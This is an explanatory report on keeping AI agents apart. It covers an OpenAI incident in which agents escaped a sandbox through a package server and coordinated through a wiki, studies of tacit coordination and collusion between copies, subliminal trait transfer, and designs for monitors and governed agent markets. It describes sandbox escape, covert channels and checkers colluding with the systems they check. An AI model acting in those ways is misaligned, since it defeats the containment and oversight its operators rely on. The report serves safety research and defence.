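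A shared service can undermine separate layers of containment, as happened at OpenAI on July 9. Two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet, and a second layer, OpenAI's network controls, stopped it. But those controls had to let agents reach the package server, and the agent got out by exploiting flaws there.

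OpenAI has since concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. It also warns that unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap in a previously secure system.

### OpenAI's redesign

On July 20, OpenAI began an emergency lockdown of the research environment. It required a micro virtual machine for every workload, initially denied all outbound network access, and blocked the package server before removing it. Its August report describes a permanent design that was partly unfinished at the time.

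| Measure | Purpose | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code | Keep the code away from the host | Required |
| Separate network controls around the sandbox and the whole cluster of computers | Prevent one failure from opening a route out | In place for high-risk or untrusted code |
| No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work, apart from a cached service for specific tasks | Block routes through other systems | In force |
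| Isolation, restriction or replacement of shared services | Remove routes around the other barriers | Under way |
| Regular security tests by OpenAI's own models | Find gaps before other agents do | In development |
| A tool to stop evaluations across the company | Let staff end a run quickly | In development |

OpenAI also now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This addresses the mistake of June 27, when staff saw the message board and let the run continue.

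The redesign addresses the right weaknesses, especially the shared services, but the August report gives no test results for it. Virtual machines are a limited safeguard against agents this capable, so isolation depends heavily on the network controls and the unfinished work on shared services. The cached internet service also needs scrutiny, because it could carry signals between agents if they share a cache and their requests change its contents.

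OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already knew about the incident when it made this assessment, so the assessment is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar incident.

The plan also covers which destinations agents can reach in more detail than whether they can influence one another, although it lists unauthorised coordination between agents as something staff should escalate. OpenAI could test for such influence by turning the definition of noninterference into an experiment. It could plant an agent that tries to leave messages, run other agents with and without it, and check for any change in what the others can observe, which would reveal a channel. Finding no change would be reassuring but would not prove that no channel exists,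 because the planted agent might have missed one.

### Proving that systems are separate

Formal verification tries to settle the question with a mathematical proof. Noninterference concerns every possible sequence of actions, and nobody can test them all. Goguen and Meseguer found a way around this, the unwinding theorem, which reduces the task to checking single steps. In Rushby's version, a system is secure if it meets three conditions:

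- If two states of the machine look the same to B, they give B the same outputs.
- If two states look the same to B, they still look the same after the same action in each.
- An action by anyone who must not affect B leaves B's view unchanged.

If each step preserves B's view, then a sequence of any length does too.

Experts have made mistakes even in this small area of mathematics. Goguen and Meseguer later recognised that their first attempt to cover channel control was wrong. Rushby argued that a later theorem by other researchers was also wrong, and had a computer check his own proof.

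A proof about a design may not hold for the finished program. Goguen and Meseguer warned that someone must also verify that the code matches the design, including how it handles memory and interruptions. Ordinary methods of developing a program from its design don't reliably preserve security, according to *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*. Suppose a design lets a server list files in any order. Code that lists them alphabetically when A is idle and in reverse when A is busy would follow the design, but B could tell from the order whether A was busy.

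Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents, with commands for copying a conversation or clearing it so that later steps can't draw on it. A computer-checked proof shows that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference, whatever the AI model replies. The guarantee applies to the software around the model. It doesn't cover information that leaks through whether a program ever finishes, or an agent that breaks out through a flaw in the operating system.

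### What isolation costs

How much isolation slows a job depends on how long the job takes. In the healthcare system, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, at most about 1% of the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model took to respond. Starting a new virtual machine adds a negligible delay to an hour-long job, but if it takes 200 milliseconds and the program runs for 50, startup accounts for four-fifths of the total time. Airlock slows file access and short messages by less than 15% but cuts network capacity by at least half, which Abdollahi and colleagues expect to have little effect on typical agent tasks.

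Some software also fails to run properly under stronger isolation. Sandlock notes that gVisor can cause trouble for tools that build programs, because they depend on small details of how a kernel behaves.

Restricting an AI system's access usually reduces its usefulness more than slowing it down does. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier, and its developers are more productive as a result. Anthropic considers both how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but wider access increases the possible damage.

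Removing access can also create a safety problem. OpenAI's agents looked for ways out of the sandbox when they couldn't do their tasks inside it. An operator who tightens a sandbox therefore has to remove or change the tasks that the new limits make impossible, or give agents an acceptable way to report that they can't finish.

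## Can separated systems act together without communicating?

Two AI systems can behave alike even if an operator closes every channel between them, including covert ones, because they may have had similar training. Similarly, students who take an exam in separate rooms may make the same mistake because they had the same teacher.

Separated systems can act together in three ways. They may react alike to the same situation. They may try to match each other by choosing the most obvious option. Or each may reason about what a copy of itself will do. Reacting alike takes no skill or intent, so it is probably the most pressing concern with today's systems.

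### A thousand instances

Suppose a company runs a thousand instances of one model, and each has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. On average, one instance misbehaves per day however closely their behaviour is correlated, but stronger correlation makes it more likely that many will misbehave on the same day.

| | Independent instances | Ten groups of 100, each acting as one | All thousand acting as one |
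|---|---|---|---|
| Average number that misbehave | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none do | 37% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Chance that at least 100 do | Practically zero | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 do | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.1% |

If a thousand AI instances each have a 0.1% chance of misbehaving on any given day and behave independently, the chance that ten or more misbehave on the same day is about 1 in 9 million, so a company that can cope with ten has little to fear. But if they all behave the same way, there is a 0.1% chance each day that all thousand misbehave, or about a 31% chance of it happening at least once in a year.

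Correlation also makes the problem harder to find. A tester who puts all thousand instances in a single situation will see at least one failure 63% of the time if the instances are independent, but only 0.1% of the time if they all behave identically. In the second case, adding more instances doesn't help, and the tester would need a thousand different situations to reach a 63% chance.

Real instances fall in between. Suppose that on 0.1% of days, every instance reads a file that makes half of them misbehave. This adds only 0.5 to the average number of failures per day, but on such a day about 500 instances fail together. Anderson suggests that a lab's main code repository or a very common website could expose many agents to one trigger like this. He warns that a safety argument based on models having no lasting hidden goal would not cover this danger, because copies could all pick up the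 same bad goal from their surroundings. He does not estimate how strong the correlation is.

AI models have a strong tendency to give matching answers without communicating, at least when the answers are harmless. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models from 2025 and earlier 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world", 50 times each. The researchers gave them no reason to match. Two copies of a model gave the same answer 58% of the time, two different models 36%, and two people 14%. When the researchers asked the models to think thoroughly first, the figure for copies fell to 45%, so some of the similarity came from quick, habitual answers.

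Similar AI systems can do harm even when each one works as intended. Ballestero and colleagues describe a simplified job market in which two firms use AI to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If one AI reads CVs and the other reads reference letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both read the same documents, they make the same mistakes and the figure drops to 69%.

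### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how people coordinate when they can't talk. In one of his examples, two people win a prize if both say "heads" or both say "tails". The two options are equally good, but most people say "heads" and win. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. Similarly, two strangers who have to meet in a city without arranging a place or time might both go to the main station at noon.

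A focal point works only if both sides want to match, see the options under the same names, and expect the same option to stand out. Without names or other cues, neither side can do better than choosing at random, which gives a 1% chance of matching when there are 100 options.

Ballestero and colleagues also told their subjects they would be rewarded only for matching a partner. Copies of a model matched 72% of the time, different models 52%, and people 31%. The models changed their answers in order to match. They said "1" only 5.8% of the time when asked for any positive number, but 78.8% of the time when trying to match. When the reward was for giving different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Copies therefore have difficulty acting independently even when they are trying to.

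Models coordinate less well when the obvious choice depends on culture. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models in the main analysis were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order.

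#### Finding a meeting place

Matching answers is harmless in itself, but two systems can also use a focal point to work out where to leave each other messages. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, tested this with a game modelled on the wiki that agents had used as a message board. Copies of a model took a four-question quiz, each with notes containing only half the answers. They could all write to one wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read a page only by typing its exact title. The instructions forbade sharing answers and didn't mention that the other players were copies.

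Averaged over five models, a copy that lacked an answer found and used the one on another copy's page 17% of the time with two copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. Many copies had simply reworded the question as a title in the same way.

Larger groups do better because a copy needs to match only one of the others. If each of h copies that know the answer has a chance π of having posted it under the title that a searcher tries, the searcher finds it with probability

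1 − (1 − π)ʰ

If π is 10%, this probability is 10% for one such copy, 57% for eight and 99.9% for 64. The measured rates rose more slowly, partly because a searcher that tries an unusual title finds nothing however many copies there are, and partly because some models rarely posted. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B.

Whether models obeyed the rule against sharing answers mattered more than how capable they were. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never shared answers under the rule, but did so in 55% of cases without it. Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 almost never shared them either way. The rule reduced sharing in eight of 14 models, and more capable models did not share more. The larger groups included only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the increase with group size may not hold for leading models.

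The copies found one another without exchanging messages by choosing the same title on a wiki they could all write to. Without a shared place to write, choosing the same title would have achieved nothing.

#### When two conventions are equally good

Some problems have no focal point, and a sensible agent should notice this. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, but the two have never agreed whether "on" means cat or dog. If each player picks a meaning at random, their average score is zero. The first player can instead give up 5 points to show the animal directly, which guarantees the pair a total of 5.

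Many models used the light anyway and treated their own arbitrary code as the natural one. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for cat, so it did well with copies of itself and badly with other models. GPT-5.2 paid to show the animal about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, that rate fell to about 5%, and it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. It apparently still expected its copy to understand.

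Most of these models are now old, so their failures offer limited reassurance. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked newer agents to write programs that could play cooperative games with unknown partners. The agents could test a program only against itself. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, players trained by a standard method averaged 172 points with their own training partner but 36 with a partner from a separate training run. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200 points with themselves and 196 with programs from its other runs. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together.

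The players in these games share a task and can respond to each other's moves, and the agents had instructions to cooperate with strangers. Fully isolated systems cannot respond to each other's moves, so the results are better evidence that agents could cooperate soon after a barrier fails than that they could cooperate while it is intact.

### Reasoning about a copy

An agent in a prisoner's dilemma may know that the other player is a copy of itself. Suppose both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 each if they both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. The standard advice is to betray, because betraying earns more points whatever the other player does.

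Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, from the 1980s, leads to the opposite advice. If two players reason in the same way, they will reach the same conclusion, so the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each, and both should cooperate. The copies need not be perfect. If q is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, cooperating is worth 3q on average and betraying is worth q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is better when

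q > 5/7 ≈ 71%

The argument assumes that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. Evidential decision theory accepts this, but causal decision theory rejects it because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's. Each agent also has to believe that the other is similar and reasons this way.

Some models act on such reasoning. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their opponent was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of them always betrayed at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. These six switched fully from betrayal to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the similarity score was 80%, but the model returned to betrayal as the score rose further.

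Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. An agent might therefore cooperate with a supposed copy that is nothing like it, so plans between isolated agents could be unreliable.

Cooperation was much harder with more than two players. A simple calculation suggests one reason. If each of 99 other agents independently makes the same choice with a probability of 95%, the chance that all of them do is only 0.6%. This makes a plan that needs everyone very fragile, though not one that needs only a few dozen participants. Real plans also involve more than two options, so while superrationality may persuade an agent to cooperate, the agent still needs a focal point to work out what to do and when.

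#### Programs that read each other

In Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004), each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts, so the players don't have to guess how similar they are. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains, a player can then make its cooperation conditional on verifying that the other will cooperate.

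The simplest such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise betrays. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. A player that submits anything else is betrayed and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own program, according to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

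This requires each program to see the code the other actually runs. Even then, some designs that look certain to betray each other end up cooperating, and the reverse also happens, as Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) show in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. So a designer can't safely assume that two programs that look like rivals will remain rivals.

#### Yudkowsky's argument

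Yudkowsky applied this idea to advanced AI in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argues that playing different AIs off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code, or about what that code is likely to be. He writes, "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent".

In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. Another AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the designs. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants or send it an offer, because a sufficiently capable checker could work out that the commitment exists.

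For this to work, the designer must bind itself to keep its promise after it has won, and the checker must verify that commitment. Both must also prefer the deal to what they would get by doing their jobs honestly. Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences could not do the verification, so the argument is about systems much more capable than today's.

Isolation makes verification harder because neither AI can inspect the other's weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. If the checker thinks there is only a 10% chance that the designer will keep its word, the offer loses most of its value. Copies have an advantage because each knows something about the other by knowing itself, but an AI can't necessarily read or understand the weights it runs on. The experiment with random similarity scores suggests that current models can cooperate without verifying anything, but cooperation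 without verification is a much less dependable basis for a conspiracy. The experiment doesn't show how much this will change, and a safety plan for superhuman systems shouldn't depend on two of them staying rivals.

### Subliminal learning

Two systems that never interact can also share a trait because one was trained on the other's output. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can pass between models through training data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

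*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The lists don't mention cats. The researchers train a "student" model on them and ask it about its favourite animal, and the student sometimes responds enthusiastically about cats. More serious traits can spread this way too. Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, reports that models picked up violent tendencies from data that didn't refer to violence.

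The usual explanation is that a fondness for cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. If the student started with the same weights, training it to produce those numbers pushes its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, so it becomes fond of cats too. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers in the lists also destroyed the signal.

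More recent work has weakened that limit. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared students with control students whose teachers had no special preference. They counted a student as affected if it was more likely than every control to name its teacher's animal. Students were affected in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, but in only 14% when one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model. Among affected students, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points with the same model and 2.5 across the two families.

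Tang and colleagues used small models and mostly harmless preferences, so their exact rates are weak evidence about leading systems. But transfer clearly doesn't require a shared starting point. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer between unrelated models is also possible when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. A developer that trains a monitor on text written by the model it will monitor may therefore pass that model's flaws to the monitor, even after removing everything that looks suspicious from the text.

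### Making systems less alike

The most direct remedy is to use different models. Anderson recommends that a monitor should always be a different model from the one it watches, and ideally from a different family. In Tan and colleagues' game, two Qwen3-8B copies chose the same title 30% of the time and two Gemma copies 64%, but a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy matched only 5% of the time. In a group with equal numbers of each, two random copies would match about 26% of the time, compared with an average of 47% for the two single-model groups. Copies mostly found answers left by copies of the same model, so the copies of each model behaved like a separate, smaller group.

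Different models still learn from much of the same text, and in Ballestero and colleagues' matching task they agreed more often than people did. Using different models also does nothing to stop two systems from deliberately cooperating if they can predict each other well enough. Judging by the newer coding agents, this ability appears to be improving across companies.

Different training data helps, but it is harder to arrange. Among OLMo models, subliminal transfer affected 86% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, and 37% when they started from the same weights but were trained on different text datasets. Using different starting weights as well did not lower the rate further. An operator that buys two models usually can't check whether one has learned from the other's output, or both from a third model's.

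Varying the context is easier because it doesn't require a new model. An operator can give instances different instructions or different random numbers to guide their choices. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, copies matched 12% of the time, less than half as often as when they were only told to differ. But this depends on the model following the instruction. If the operator makes the random choice outside the model, for example by randomly assigning each instance a source to check, the instance can't default to the one it would usually pick.

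Operators can also avoid showing every instance the same thing at once, for example by introducing a new file or instruction to one group at a time. In the thousand-instance example, ten separate groups are practically certain never to fail all together. However, a failure of 100 instances becomes ten times as likely as a failure of all thousand was before. Splitting the instances therefore helps if the company can contain a hundred misbehaving instances, but it increases the risk of disaster if a hundred are enough to cause one.

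## What is lost by keeping AI systems apart?

Splitting instances into separate groups limits how many can work together as well as how many can fail together. On some tasks this barely reduces what the systems can achieve, but on others it prevents most of it. Isolation can also reduce safety, because systems kept apart can't check one another, and nobody can find out how they would behave as a group.

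### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, a team of about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it, and a computer has checked the proof.

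OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its agents into groups and let them send messages within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them this solution, and used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the rest. The agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, having sent 2.7 million messages. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars.

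OpenAI reports no comparison with agents working in isolation, so it is unclear how much of this success came from communication. The model was new and kept improving during the effort. The work also relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed. Still, sharing results should help most on problems with many hard steps, such as a long proof.

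A smaller experiment, *WybeCoder* (2026), did compare sharing with isolation. Its agents wrote programs along with proofs that the programs were correct, and split each proof into smaller goals. The researchers asked whether extra computing was better used by the same team or by a second team with no contact with the first. Continuing with one team was better up to about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents that worked through the task in sequence, starting afresh became better after about 22 calls. The team could therefore make good use of more than 50 times as much computing, at least on this one benchmark.

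Teams can also do worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, giving each the same amount of computing. The best team did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but the worst team did 70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could do more than 45% of the tasks.

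Customer service seems to be another poor fit for teams of agents. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent did better than a team at every level of ability when the simulated customer stayed the same, and it cost much less. Customers reveal what they want bit by bit, so a coordinator can't divide up the work in advance. The coordinator also planned without the tool descriptions, which only the database agent had. In a strict audit, only 25% of the coordinator's instructions to change records went through as issued, while the researchers had required 90%.

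OpenAI describes communication between agents as "not inherently problematic" and did not conclude from the attack on Hugging Face that its agents should stop communicating. It objects to improvised channels between agents that should be working independently. Six days after publishing that view, it began the Navier–Stokes effort. It says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place throughout, but doesn't say in its announcement whether any agents tried to get around them.

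### Drexler's case for many systems

Eric Drexler argues that combining AI systems can also make them safer. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, he imagines developers who have question-answering systems far more capable than people and want to use them to solve AI safety problems, but can't trust any of the systems. The usual objection is that any of the systems might answer deceptively, and that a second system checking the first would collude with it. Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions the developers control.

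| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Drexler's design |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Several different systems propose competing answers |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector ruins the conspiracy | Varied critics, any of which can expose a misleading answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Proposers and critics compete with one another |
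| Repeated decisions that everyone can see | Single decisions, mostly hidden from the others | Fixed systems that carry no memory from one problem to the next |
| Every system knows all of the above | Systems lack shared knowledge of important circumstances | Each system gets only the information its task requires |

Drexler later added limits on communication to the list. His case for combining systems therefore relies heavily on isolation. The AI critics examine the same answer, but they have no memory, little information about their surroundings and few ways to communicate with one another.

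The number of AI systems matters less than how many of them must cooperate for a deception to succeed. Suppose ten critics each have an independent 80% chance of going along with a deceptive answer. If a single objection is enough to block the answer, the deception succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the answer needs only a majority's support, it succeeds about 97% of the time. With 20 critics, these figures become about 1% and more than 99%. Similarly, authoritarian rulers often purge their inner circle to keep it small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup.

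However, giving every critic a veto produces many false alarms. If ten critics each wrongly object to 10% of good answers, independently of one another, at least one will object to 65% of them. A judge then has to separate the false alarms from the valid objections, which is hard when the critics understand the subject better than the judge does.

#### Would capable systems collude anyway?

Drexler's opponents doubt that such conditions would hold back systems much smarter than the people who set them up. If 20 systems would all achieve more of their goals by cooperating, each has a reason to look for a way to do it, and they may find one the designers missed. Drexler considers an extreme version of this objection where nearly isolated superintelligent systems work out that others like them exist and decide to collude. He answers that they would also work out that some of the others are unlike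 them and have the job of exposing deception, so they would recognise collusion as risky or infeasible.

This answer works less well if the critics would also gain from a deal, as in Yudkowsky's example of the AI that offers its checker half the universe. Suppose a critic values its share of a successful conspiracy 20 times as much as its reward for honest work, and gets nothing if the conspiracy fails. It should join if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the plan will succeed and the others will keep the deal. Drexler's conditions reduce that chance but do little to shrink the offer, so they protect better against systems with modest goals than against ones that want a great deal.

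Another worry is that a critic must reason well about deception to detect it, and the same skill would also make it better at conspiring. For some jobs, a narrow system that never needs to think about other minds might be safer than a group of systems that watch one another.

Drexler argues only that developers can build groups that resist collusion, which leaves room for many groups that don't. He also points out, quoting the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that nobody had set out an explicit argument for why collusion should be robust. A single example of colluding systems therefore doesn't refute him. But developers need to know whether the groups they run meet his conditions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face met very few of them. Almost all were copies of one model, they shared a message board, and the attack didn't need every agent's help, so their large numbers alone gave no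 protection.

### How different are the checkers?

Researchers have tested the diversity condition more directly than the others, by measuring how often different models make the same mistakes. To see why this matters, suppose three checkers are each wrong 10% of the time, and an operator goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

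If the checkers are always wrong on the same questions, the chance is 10%. If they act as one checker on half the questions and independently on the rest, it is 6.4%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

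The 60% figure can't be used directly in the three-checker calculation, because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. It matters most to an operator who compares two models' answers and investigates when they differ. When both models are wrong, this method would catch the problem 67% of the time if errors were random, but it catches it only about 40% of the time with real errors.

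Buying models from different companies reduces their shared errors only modestly. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on errors only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies in the first dataset. In the second, where they also adjusted for shared architecture, the difference was about seven points. Accuracy had a larger effect. In the first dataset, agreement on errors was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The more accurate models, which an operator would most want as checkers, therefore tend to make more similar mistakes. Some of this agreement could come from questions with wrong answer keys, where good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

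Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that each model they used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also underrated stronger models, because it couldn't recognise correct answers to questions it got wrong.

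Larger panels have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Correlated errors explain only part of that gap, because the vote also gave weaker models equal weight. An operator who relies on a single model instead of the vote has to know which one is best.

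At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore little evidence that the group knew much more than its majority vote showed. The hard part is telling which model is right. A critic that can point to the relevant law gives the judge something to check, which a vote count does not.

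Checking agents' work before combining it also seems to limit errors. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, agents that worked in isolation and then pooled their results amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central coordinator checked their work first.

### Testing systems together

In an isolated test, the tester chooses what an agent sees, but in a group, much of what it sees comes from other agents, which are partly responding to what it did earlier. To write a test that covered this, the tester would already have to know how the group behaves. A tester who gave one OpenAI agent an impossible task in an empty sandbox might have seen it explore the package server, but could not have learned from that test what the agent would do if it found a thousand other agents there with a plan.

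Testers need to run AI systems together under supervision, or the systems will interact for the first time in ordinary use. Testers can't try every combination. Even with only one agent of each kind, twenty kinds of agent can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups in all. Behaviour can also change with the size of a group, so testers have to concentrate on likely combinations, and someone has to keep monitoring the systems after release.

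*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to study groups of agents. It argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents, none of which has general abilities. For example, one agent could find a company's filings, another could extract the figures and a third could analyse them, while a coordinator assigned the work and wrote the report. Testing each agent separately would miss what the group could do.

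The Google DeepMind researchers suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters that exchange large amounts of information. Both methods require a place where agents can work together and people can observe them.

### Connecting systems through governed channels

A middle position between isolation and free contact is to let AI systems interact only through channels that people have designed and can close. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside world, and vice versa. A completely sealed economy would be safe but useless to anyone outside it. A completely open one would amount to agents taking part in the ordinary economy, which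 the researchers expect to happen by default.

One way to make the boundary less permeable is to give agents their own currency and limit how quickly anyone can exchange it for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold $100 million in this currency and a trading error halves its value within minutes. If the market allows people to exchange only $1 million a day, a panic can't pull much money out of ordinary banks before humans respond, though the agents' owners still lose $50 million on paper.

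#### How a governed market would work

*Distributional AGI Safety* describes the controls in more detail. Suppose a company wants its agent to buy some data and publish an analysis. The company first registers the agent under a cryptographic identity linked to the company's legal identity. The agent's registered role, such as "data analyst", determines which tools and databases it can use. The agent gets outside information through approved gateways instead of browsing the web freely. If the seller is in another part of the market, the request goes through a monitored gateway that is deliberately slow.

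The market records the sale in a log that nobody can alter. For high-risk work, the agent also has to put down a deposit, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. A person approves the analysis before it leaves the sandbox. If trading between agents surges, automatic circuit breakers can raise the cost of each transaction, slow particular agents or pause the whole market.

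Charges can also discourage harmful behaviour that breaks no rule. If an agent fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant, the other agents have to search through it, so the market would charge that agent a high fee and charge little to one that added something new.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge what they call the leakage problem. The market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel that lets it do so could also let a dangerous system out. They also doubt that human approval will be enough, because a capable system could manipulate the people involved or overwhelm them. In the Navier–Stokes effort, for example, agents sent an average of about 8.5 messages a second for 88 hours. If each message took ten seconds to read, keeping up would have taken about 85 people reading without a break. People can realistically approve only a small share of what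 agents do, such as the final results.

The researchers suggest that a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulating visible transactions is easier than interpreting a model's internal reasoning. This is plausible for fraud or overuse of shared resources. It is less convincing for sellers that keep prices high just by watching one another, or for copies of a model that make the same bad decision because of their shared training, since neither has to involve a suspicious transaction.

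#### What the evidence shows so far

Nobody has tested the whole design, but researchers have simulated parts of it. In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated groups of five to ten agents, some honest and some deceptive or hostile. The agents mostly followed fixed scripts. The researchers estimated the probability that each interaction was harmful and tested rules such as taxes, random audits and circuit breakers that froze agents with bad records.

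The agents' total welfare was more than 40% lower under strict rules than in the baseline scenario, and their interactions were no safer. The two scenarios had different mixes of agents, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Circuit breakers worked best at a moderate setting. If they froze agents too readily, they also blocked a lot of useful activity.

Making agents pay for the harm they caused had a larger effect. Total welfare fell from +262 to −67, while the share of harm stayed the same. This is weak evidence against such charges because the drop mostly reflects how the simulation works. Agents with fixed scripts can't respond to a charge by behaving better, so the charge only takes money from them. The +262 also apparently left out the harm that existed before the charge. A fair test needs agents that can adapt, and Aiersilan and Savitt say that charges can work better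 when the system also adapts which interactions it accepts.

They also cite a 2026 study by Pierucci and colleagues, which found that automatic enforcement of rules reduced collusion much more than writing the rules into agents' instructions did. This finding, like the COLOSSEUM result on auditing secret channels, supports using supervised channels.

*AgentCity* (2026) goes further and proposes a constitution for an economy of agents, with separate powers and public records on a blockchain. The paper acknowledges that many of its safety and performance figures are untested hypotheses. The same team designed both the defences and the attacks used to test them, so the attacks were limited by the team's understanding of the design's weaknesses. The design relies on a group of adjudicators but doesn't settle who governs them. The paper also warns that somebody could use the official-looking records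 to make a harmful business appear legitimate.

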